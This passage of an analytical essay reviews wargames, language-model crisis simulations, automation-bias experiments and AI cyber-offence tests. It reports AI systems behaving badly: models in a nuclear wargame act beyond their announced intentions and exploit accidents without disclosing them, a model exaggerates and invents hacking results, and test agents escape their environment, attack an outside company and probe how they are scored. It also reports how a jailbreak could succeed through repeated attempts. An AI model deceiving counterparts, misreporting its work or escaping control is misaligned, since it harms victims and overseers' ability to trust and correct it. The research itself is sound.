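The first account covers six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks Washington for direct support.

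Predd and colleagues found that players agreed more readily on how to help American companies than on what to do about China. Players often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified sensitive or even classified data that the government could share with the laboratories. On China, those who worried more about falling behind than about AI itself wanted to hold back the Chinese programme or speed up the American one, while those who worried more about safety would have given up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

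Players' beliefs about the value of getting AGI first mattered just as much. Those who thought it would give the first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, carried out faster than the government's normal procedures allow. They also took a different view of measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Mueller had argued that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, and in this exercise players who had heard the same briefing favoured different responses depending on those beliefs. But the designers did not assign the beliefs at random, so players who already favoured confronting China may have adopted the view of AGI that justified it.

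The players had no way to check anyone's claims. They had to judge whether China could meet its deadline and whether the American company really had AGI, and they wanted a government team that could quickly assess how long any advantage would last. They did not have to judge whether Beijing had decided to race, which real analysts still disagree about, because the scenario stated that it had.

The crisis starts outside the military domain, over budgets, power supplies and a company's test results. The players themselves raised military issues when they discussed how far to risk stability for a lead.

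### An attack that nobody can attribute

Robot Insurgency begins with hackers of unknown origin taking over cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through networks around the world and begun to seize factories.

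RAND ran the scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seven were current or former US officials of the most senior rank, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one government staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

In all four runs, the players first asked who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to mobilise rapidly to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They saw that they could not do all of this. A government that mobilises against China will find it hard to ask for China's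 help a week later. The players were prepared to escalate from a cyber crisis to a conventional confrontation at sea, and they could have done so by wrongly blaming China, which was not the culprit in the scenario.

Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming made them favour more aggressive responses. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening the networks that carry military orders and isolating suspect data centres. After learning about the rogue agents, they considered counterattacks ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any such crisis, to discuss AI that nobody controls. They also wanted plans prepared in advance to deter other states from exploiting the confusion.

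A later set of exercises suggests that much depends on who the suspect is. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, which removed most of the government's leverage.

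This crisis began in cyberspace and stayed there because of the issues that dominated the discussion. Officials argued about when a wave of attacks becomes a national emergency, whether to act against a company that the state had promoted, and whether to share intelligence about the threat with possible adversaries. They could not test the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. They knew that the attackers were criminals, so they had no rival state to punish. The comparison with Robot Insurgency is loose, since European governments also have far fewer forces near Taiwan to mobilise.

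The Day After AGI series also covers crises outside the usual military domains. In its Viral Uplift scenario (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, and several states and armed groups race to acquire similar weapons. Across ten runs, 119 players debated whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and what should count as grounds for escalation. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak.

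### Racing over many turns

An exercise with only two turns is too short to show how a rivalry develops. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race for transformative AI, lasts longer and has opposing teams. Some players represent the American and Chinese governments, and others represent AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The teams divide their effort between making AI more capable and making it safe, and they can negotiate with, regulate, spy on or obstruct one another. Facilitators decide whether uncertain actions succeed. A team that builds the most powerful AI without doing enough safety work risks a catastrophe that harms everybody.

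By 2024 the game's facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years and had seen some patterns recur. Racing made the simulated world less stable. Governments and companies had trouble reconciling their interests. Teams often reached international agreements that were hard to keep intact, much like the treaty in RAND's story The Corked Bottle. Unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game. The contest begins in the laboratories, outside any military domain, and players regularly extend it into cyberspace, where a developer with weak security can lose its lead.

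Facilitators also came to see cooperation between rivals as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. This partly reflects the rules, under which reckless development can ruin everyone, much like the shared loss in Abraham and colleagues' model. The fragility of the players' agreements is more informative, because nothing required them to distrust each other after signing.

The games are poor evidence of how likely war is. Facilitators influence how often an attack or a negotiation succeeds, so even an exact count of the games that ended in fighting would partly reflect their judgement. The lessons also rest on facilitators' experience, and a facilitator may remember a dramatic collapse better than an uneventful game.

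### An experiment with the rival's AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), comes closer to a scientific test. In 2023 the Washington think tank recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security to play the leaders of Green State, which has a treaty with Orange State, a small country. Orange has a dispute at sea with Purple State, and both Purple and Green have nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or Russia.

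It then assigned players at random to two rooms. Both groups knew that Purple used AI throughout its armed forces and government, and both received the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also got an intelligence estimate of how capable Purple's AI was compared with Green's. The other was told that this was unknown. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated whatever the players did:

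1. The dispute at sea became a crisis, and each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
2. Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers, amid jamming and cyber intrusions.
3. Purple struck Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, airfields and ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

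The designers moved the crisis from the sea to cyberspace, and then to space and nuclear warning. But the players chose which part of Purple's military network to attack in retaliation.

| | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Mildest responses chosen in round 1** | 10 | 4 |
| **Middle-strength responses chosen in round 1** | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| **Target favoured in discussion** | Systems that support decisions | Weapons |
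| **Answer to the large strikes in round 3** | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still without nuclear weapons |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Players who did not know how Purple used AI argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate", striking harder to make up for poor intelligence. Those who knew hoped that restraint would leave Purple a way out, and discussed sending signals to its algorithms as well as its leaders. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall strategy, the average strength of their first responses, choice of targets or estimates of the nuclear risk.

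The experiment cannot support CSIS's reading of these results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Purple had AI in both rooms, so the comparison shows the effect of knowing about a rival's AI but does not show what would happen in a crisis without AI. CSIS itself recommends adding a group whose rival has no AI.

The groups were also too small to rule out any but large differences. With 14 or 15 people in each, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 25% against 75%, but less than a 20% chance of detecting 40% against 60%. The one positive finding could be a false positive, since six comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one about 26% of the time even if the briefing had no effect. The finding is plausible because the players' stated reasons fit it, but somebody should repeat the experiment before a government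 relies on it.

The players' discussions included ideas that the statistics don't capture. Players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to watch Purple, then realised that Purple's warning software might mistake this for preparations to attack. Some answered that wars are so rare in the data that such software would tend to predict peace, which would make false alarms less likely but also make it more likely to miss a real attack. Others thought it would be dangerous to cut Purple's communications, because its AI would keep giving advice based on old information. Players were also reluctant to bomb the data centres that process military information, because these often share a site with civilian power and telecommunications.

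### Advisers, scripts and small groups

Even a former cabinet member behaves differently in an exercise, where nobody can die and the meeting ends after two hours, than in a real crisis. Most players also act as advisers, whom a leader may overrule, so an exercise that reproduces advisers' opinions accurately can still predict the wrong decision. In October 1962, most of President Kennedy's inner circle at first favoured bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade.

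The designers' choices limit what players can discover. RAND's team emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency because the possible harm is so large, so the players' wish for weapons against a rogue AI is not evidence that a rogue AI is likely. In the CSIS game, Purple escalated in every round, and players who had tried diplomacy had seen it fail twice before they chose between limited and heavy strikes. Almost all the players in these exercises also saw the crisis from a Western government's point of view. CSIS says it would like more players from outside the United States, and running a mirror-image version of Two Moonshots with Chinese players might show whether both sides would misread each other in the same way.

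Playing a wargame hundreds of times would reduce the effect of chance on the results, but it would not correct a false premise, such as a rival that always escalates. An article in War on the Rocks separates analytic wargames, which researchers run many times under controlled conditions to test a hypothesis, from games meant for teaching or exploration. A Stanford game that compared experts with language models is analytic. So is Tantalus, a game about deterrence in cyberspace that War on the Rocks describes. Its players choose an action before they receive threats from the others, which could show whether a threat changes anyone's mind.

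Exploratory games are useful because other players can raise problems that a planner would miss alone. Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. For example, a planner who wrote separate plans for a Chinese attack and a rogue AI could easily miss the conflict between mobilising against China and needing its help, though it is obvious once somebody points it out. A single group can find such a conflict, so the small number of runs matters much less here than when estimating how often leaders would attack.

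In *Playing the Future*, Curry makes a related case for cyber conflict, which lacks conventional war's long record of campaigns. He uses repeated games about past operations to study what attackers intended and how well they did. Designers of games about AGI can't check their scripts this way because they have no past operations to replay. In Breakwater, RAND at least asks players directly when they would use force to slow a rival's AI programme, a choice that Robot Insurgency and the CSIS game leave out.

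A game can also change the minds of the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. In 1983 the US secretary of defense and the country's most senior general took part in Proud Prophet, a secret war game that used real war plans. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, limited nuclear strikes meant to make the Soviet side back down led instead to an all-out exchange, and American officials afterwards dropped some of the ideas they had tried. A single game could not show how Moscow would really have responded.

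## Experiments with language models and with people

A crisis exercise takes up many officials' time and produces only one result. When language models play the leaders, researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. These games show how models behave, but in a real crisis a model would mostly affect events through the people who read its advice. Survey experiments test how people treat such advice and how they react when an enemy gives a machine control of its weapons.

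### The first games between models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, put copies of one language model in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Each game began either in peacetime, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. Conciliatory actions scored −2, ordinary ones 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation such as trade restrictions 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. One nuclear strike therefore counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, and a different scale would give different average scores.

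All five models in the test escalated, sometimes from a peaceful start and often in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most erratic. It is a version of GPT-4 that was not trained to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The other four were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. All five models are now more than three years old, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models.

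*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts, 107 in the first version of the study and 214 in the final one, played in teams. The crisis involved a new American weapon that used AI, and the researchers varied what teams heard about its accuracy, its crew's training and China's aims. Language models then simulated teams in the same crisis.

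People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed on the others, and the models could be more aggressive. The level of aggression depended on the model and on whether it wrote out a discussion between team members before deciding. These discussions contained little real exchange. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, whereas one stubborn sceptic can change a human team's decision.

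*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical safeguards to an existing war game for language models, and escalation fell substantially throughout. The study concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The result does not fully support that conclusion, because military staff would have to keep the safeguards in place during a crisis, when someone may want more forceful options.

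### A nuclear crisis with newer models

Payne (2026) ran a more detailed contest at King's College London, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

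On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. Eleven led up to all-out conventional war, and ten involved nuclear threats or attacks. Each of the 30 had a hidden value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the action with the higher value generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

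| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Actions that matched the announcement** | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| **Average error in forecasting the opponent** | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| **Games in which it reached "limited nuclear use" or higher** | 86% | 64% | 79% |

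Low on the ladder, Claude's action matched its announcement 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, which covers nuclear demonstrations, threats and limited use, in 70% of cases it went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see its recent record but did not adjust. Payne treats this pattern as deliberate deception and quotes the model's private reasoning in support. He also acknowledges that the reason a model or a person states may be a justification that played no part in the choice.

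The models usually forecast well. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, less than the 100 points between threatening an enemy's forces with nuclear weapons and carrying out a limited strike. The serious errors came when an opponent changed its habits. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and its rival, Gemini, treated GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs. On turn 19 of 20, Gemini forecast a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which a random accident in the game turned into an attack on cities.

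GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under a deadline. It reached "limited nuclear use" or higher in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suggests that human-feedback training makes the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this reluctance. This is plausible, but the deadline scenarios also had higher stakes. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy their government. The number of games was also small, and if deadlines made no difference, chance would still split GPT-5.2's wins this unevenly about 6% of the time. Even so, a defence ministry that had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have thought it too passive and would not have expected it to escalate so far under a deadline.

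### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

Press accounts of the study disagree about what happened in 95% of the games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says models threatened nuclear strikes, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* says they carried them out. Payne's paper reports the 95% figure for two different outcomes. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and warnings, in 95% of games, and at least one side did so in every game. At least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher rung in 20 of the 21 games, which is also 95%. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

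The second figure probably overstates actual use, because two of the higher rungs are threats to attack cities. Payne notes that players made such threats three times when no one had used a nuclear weapon, so up to three of the 20 games may have included no nuclear attack. Strategic nuclear war, the top rung, occurred three times.

Accidents also raised the totals. Once a player had reached the nuclear rungs, each action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally moving up one to three rungs, and accidents never moved an action down. A single rung separates a nuclear threat from limited nuclear use. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents caused two of the three strategic wars, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. The post objects that Payne describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far, although it had chosen lower rungs both times.

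None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this alarming, but his rules gave them little reason to concede. A player that chose a lower rung than its opponent usually lost territory, and the score counted territory, not deaths. A real leader who gives up a disputed border region saves lives and may stay in office. The lack of concessions is therefore better evidence of how the models play a contest for territory than of how they would weigh the costs of a war.

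Nuclear threats in the games rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. For actions at "limited nuclear use" or above, the figure was 14% or 18%, since Payne gives two counts. When two copies of Claude played each other, each rated the other's threats as credible, but the game still reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. MAIM and other deterrence proposals assume that a credible threat restrains a rival.

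### The same questions, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 situations, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the deciding country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models each answered every prompt five times.

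In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. They chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. GPT-5.2 had very different results in this study and in Payne's, partly because Payne's figure is for whole games rather than single decisions. His games contained about 31 actions each, counting both sides. If every action had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. At a 10% chance, 96% would. Payne's deadlines, his scoring and a hostile opponent may account for the rest of the difference.

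The models also gave inconsistent answers. The table shows how often all five answers to an escalation prompt were identical, and how often the five included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option.

| Model | All five identical | Nuclear and non-nuclear mixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72% | 13% |
| **ERNIE** | 49% | 17% |
| **Claude** | 47% | 17% |
| **GPT** | 47% | 21% |
| **Qwen** | 37% | 27% |
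| **Llama** | 36% | 20% |
| **GLM** | 31% | 34% |
| **DeepSeek** | 25% | 42% |

Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases, so consistency does not make a model cautious. A model's country of origin does not predict its behaviour either. GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and ERNIE chose them least, and all three are Chinese.

The country making the decision affected the answers more than the wording did. Averaged across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for only three models, by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be realistic, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear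 use, and a quarter of the reviewed answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if a model exaggerates North Korea's readiness to use nuclear weapons, an American staff that uses it to play the enemy will expect an attack too soon and may want to pre-empt it.

A model's behaviour in a crisis also poorly predicted its behaviour elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. This was partly because the arms-control questions only let models choose whether or not to cooperate. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

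Language may also affect the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues used only English, and they cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. They also had no human experts answer the same questions, so their results don't show whether a general would threaten nuclear use more or less often than GLM.

### From a game to a real staff

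Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about language models and little else. A game without people leaves out the human judgement that war games are meant to study.

Panda and Reddie also think the texts that models are trained on make escalation likely. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private meetings whose records are not in the training data. This is a good explanation of why models might threaten too readily, though nobody has tested it by training models on different texts. Panda and Reddie credit Payne with the idea that human-feedback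 training makes models escalate, but his hypothesis is closer to the opposite, that such training restrains them until the pressure becomes too great.

Payne expects models to advise strategists more and more, but not to command nuclear forces. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Jensen and colleagues also count Russia, India and Pakistan among the states that have promised, in some form, to keep people in control of nuclear use. A model's advice could still lead to a mistake, as the misidentified Chinese vessel suggests.

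A model could be safer or more dangerous as an adviser than as a player. Staff would ask for several options and compare them, so they might reject a single reckless suggestion. But an officer who already wants to escalate could exploit inconsistent answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, the officer can repeat the question until it does, then present that answer as independent support. A military system would also have its own instructions and documents, so it could behave differently from the public models in these tests.

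Leo Keay tried to make the simulations more realistic by giving a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises. For *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, he ran the model hundreds of times through hypothetical wars between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and between the United States and both China and Russia in 2035. A side tended to be the first to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival was in question, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. The wars most often ended in stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage.

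Keay says his exercises with people led to similar conclusions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had received lessons from such exercises before it played. The finding still deserves attention because it points to a danger that military planners might overlook. If AI-enabled drones let one side win a conventional war quickly, they could bring the other side to the point of using nuclear weapons, even without threatening any of those weapons.

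### Whether people follow a machine's advice

A model's tendency to recommend escalation matters only to the extent that people act on its recommendations. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of consultations, and each recommendation raises the chance that a staff will propose one by 10 percentage points, the model adds 2 points to the overall chance. If the staff deferred to the model more often, so that each recommendation raised the chance by 50 points, the model would add 10. The war games estimate how often models recommend escalation, and experiments on automation bias help estimate how much those recommendations sway people.

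*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. A real mistake of this kind killed both crew members of a British Tornado in 2003, when an American Patriot battery in the Gulf shot it down after the battery's system mistook it for a missile. Participants could change their answer after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

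People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own judgement and how the adviser was described.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make an officer more likely to accept a machine's mistake. But Horowitz and Kahn could not assign knowledge of AI at random. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in education or temperament, so the experiment does not show that more training would remove the bias. The participants were also members of the public, and no commander was waiting for their answers.

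Yasir Atalan, who co-wrote the nuclear benchmark, has described an unfinished CSIS study that comes closer to the conditions of a real military staff. His team showed military officers advice from AI models. Some officers received recommendations to escalate, and others received options without escalation. Atalan said the advice changed their decisions, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. He gave no sample size or measure of the effect, so his claim supports the worry about hawkish advice but doesn't establish how large the problem is. Officers who follow a model's advice to escalate might also follow advice to avoid war.

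### Whether an automated attack seems less deliberate

*Computer Says, “War”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) identifies two ways AI can enter a decision to use force. It can give advice, or it can carry out automated self-defence, in which a machine responds to an attack before any leader has decided to fight. The other side's reaction to the machine depends on how much harm it judges the machine did and whether it believes anybody intended that harm.

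There is some evidence about harm. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which national security professionals faced a crisis involving either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and found that drones limited escalation. This finding fits President Trump's decision in 2019 not to retaliate for a lost drone. But this evidence concerns the loss of a machine, and a state might be much less forgiving if a machine killed its sailors. The RAND dissertation's survey of Russians measured support for starting a war, so it does not settle how a state would respond to such an attack either.

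*Out of the Loop Again* reports experiments in which British members of parliament and two samples of the British public considered a Russian invasion of Estonia accompanied by nuclear threats. Threats that relied on an automated launch system could seem more credible than other threats, and could make people more willing to back down. Handing the launch to a machine removes the leader's chance to change his mind, which is the kind of commitment that Schelling described. Payne points out that this effect on credibility is troubling for stability because it gives leaders a reason to automate.

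An announced threat is easier to interpret than an unexplained attack. Accidents caused unexplained attacks in 18 of Payne's 21 games, 46 times in all. Only the player that had the accident knew about it. The game prompted models to consider revealing their accidents, but none told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, and some tried to exploit the fear it had caused. Their opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Payne interprets this as a well-known human error, in which people explain others' actions by their character and ignore their circumstances. But the opponents saw only the action and had little reason to suspect an accident.

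A real government would have more information, such as radar tracks, intercepted messages and perhaps a telephone call from the other capital. It would also know that an aggressor might blame a malfunction. An experiment to test whether autonomy itself makes the response milder would have to keep the number of deaths the same while varying whether a person or a machine chose the target and whether the weapon's owner admitted a fault. If admitting a fault reduced retaliation, states would have good reason to agree in advance on how to make an admission and what evidence to provide with it. Without that evidence, a state could reduce retaliation for a deliberate attack by disguising it as an accident.

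## What has been observed in cyberspace

Researchers can measure an AI model's skill at hacking more directly than its judgement in a crisis, because they can build a network from ordinary software and let the model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, runs such tests on new models, often before their release. In 2026 the models' scores rose faster than the institute expected, but every test lacked something that a well-defended state would have.

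### Longer tasks and harder networks

AISI estimates the longest cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

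The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. The tasks are also self-contained puzzles, so AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack.

| Range | Network | Completed attacks | Missing from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
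| **The Last Ones** | Small company, 32 steps along a planted route | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | Defenders, defensive software, any penalty for setting off alarms |
| **Cooling Tower** | Small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 | The same |
| **Zero Energy** | Hardened company network, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none | Anyone responding to the attack, cloud services, real users |

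On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the newest result, which comes from the Zero Energy cyber range. The institute had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The model succeeded twelve times in a row, but this does not prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about 5% of the time.

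Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

### From a test network to a defended state

A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, so the test barely measured their ability to break in from outside. The range had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber authority, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that many real networks may be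 less secure than the simulated one. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and a bigger budget or a human operator could improve on them.

Besides controlling a network, a wartime attacker has to find a system whose loss would hurt the enemy, stay hidden until the right moment, and then cause a useful effect. A test run that ends within hours or days cannot show whether a model would stay hidden for months.

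The low price matters more when an attacker targets a whole country than when it targets a single network. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000 in computing. If only one in 100 succeeded, the attacker would control ten networks. A well-run defence ministry might not be among them, but its suppliers or the local power company might.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own scale. A model qualifies if it can, without help, find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general objective. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the label describes what a model can do with suitable tools and access. It is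 not a forecast that an attack on a particular government would succeed.

According to SecurityWeek, Astra got a perfect score in the company's tests at turning known flaws into working attacks, and it found two unknown flaws by itself. Its results were more mixed in an outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which gave the model objectives to achieve against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra completed 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%.

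Customers get a more restricted model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this model refuses 91.5% of requests that use tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of getting through at least once, though repeated attempts could alert the company.

A state might avoid the safeguards by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. In AISI's 2025 tests, such models trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months. AISI later found a narrower gap but warned that open models might not match the most recent jumps. It now thinks open-weight models may have skills comparable to Astra's in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

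### Espionage with a commercial model

States were using AI agents against real targets before Astra existed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. China denied involvement.

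Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. Some security researchers doubted this estimate and complained that the company had released none of the technical traces needed to check it. Anthropic also acknowledged in its report that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to verify its results.

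Part of the dispute is about how to measure the AI's share of the work. If an AI takes 1,000 actions and a person approves five of them, the AI has done 99.5% of the work by number of actions. But the person may have chosen the victims and decided what to steal, which are the decisions other governments would hold a state responsible for. Judged by who made those decisions, the campaign was an ordinary espionage operation that AI made much faster.

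It also shows that a victim can infer little about the attacker from the identity of the model. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese operation ran on an American company's AI. Anthropic could connect the operation to China because it could see how its customers were using Claude. A state that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such record. China has good models of its own, and Remler (2026) judges in *Red Lines*, a study for CNAS, that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

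Governments have since reported more attacks that involved AI. According to The Jakarta Post, separate attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department in late 2026. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the British attack, on the Department for Work and Pensions, "AI-enabled", and that some services were still offline a week later. Neither outlet names a culprit, and the term "AI-enabled" doesn't identify one, because criminals and governments can both obtain such tools.

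### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In three cases disclosed in 2026, AI agents under test acted against outsiders without being told to. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after escaping the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

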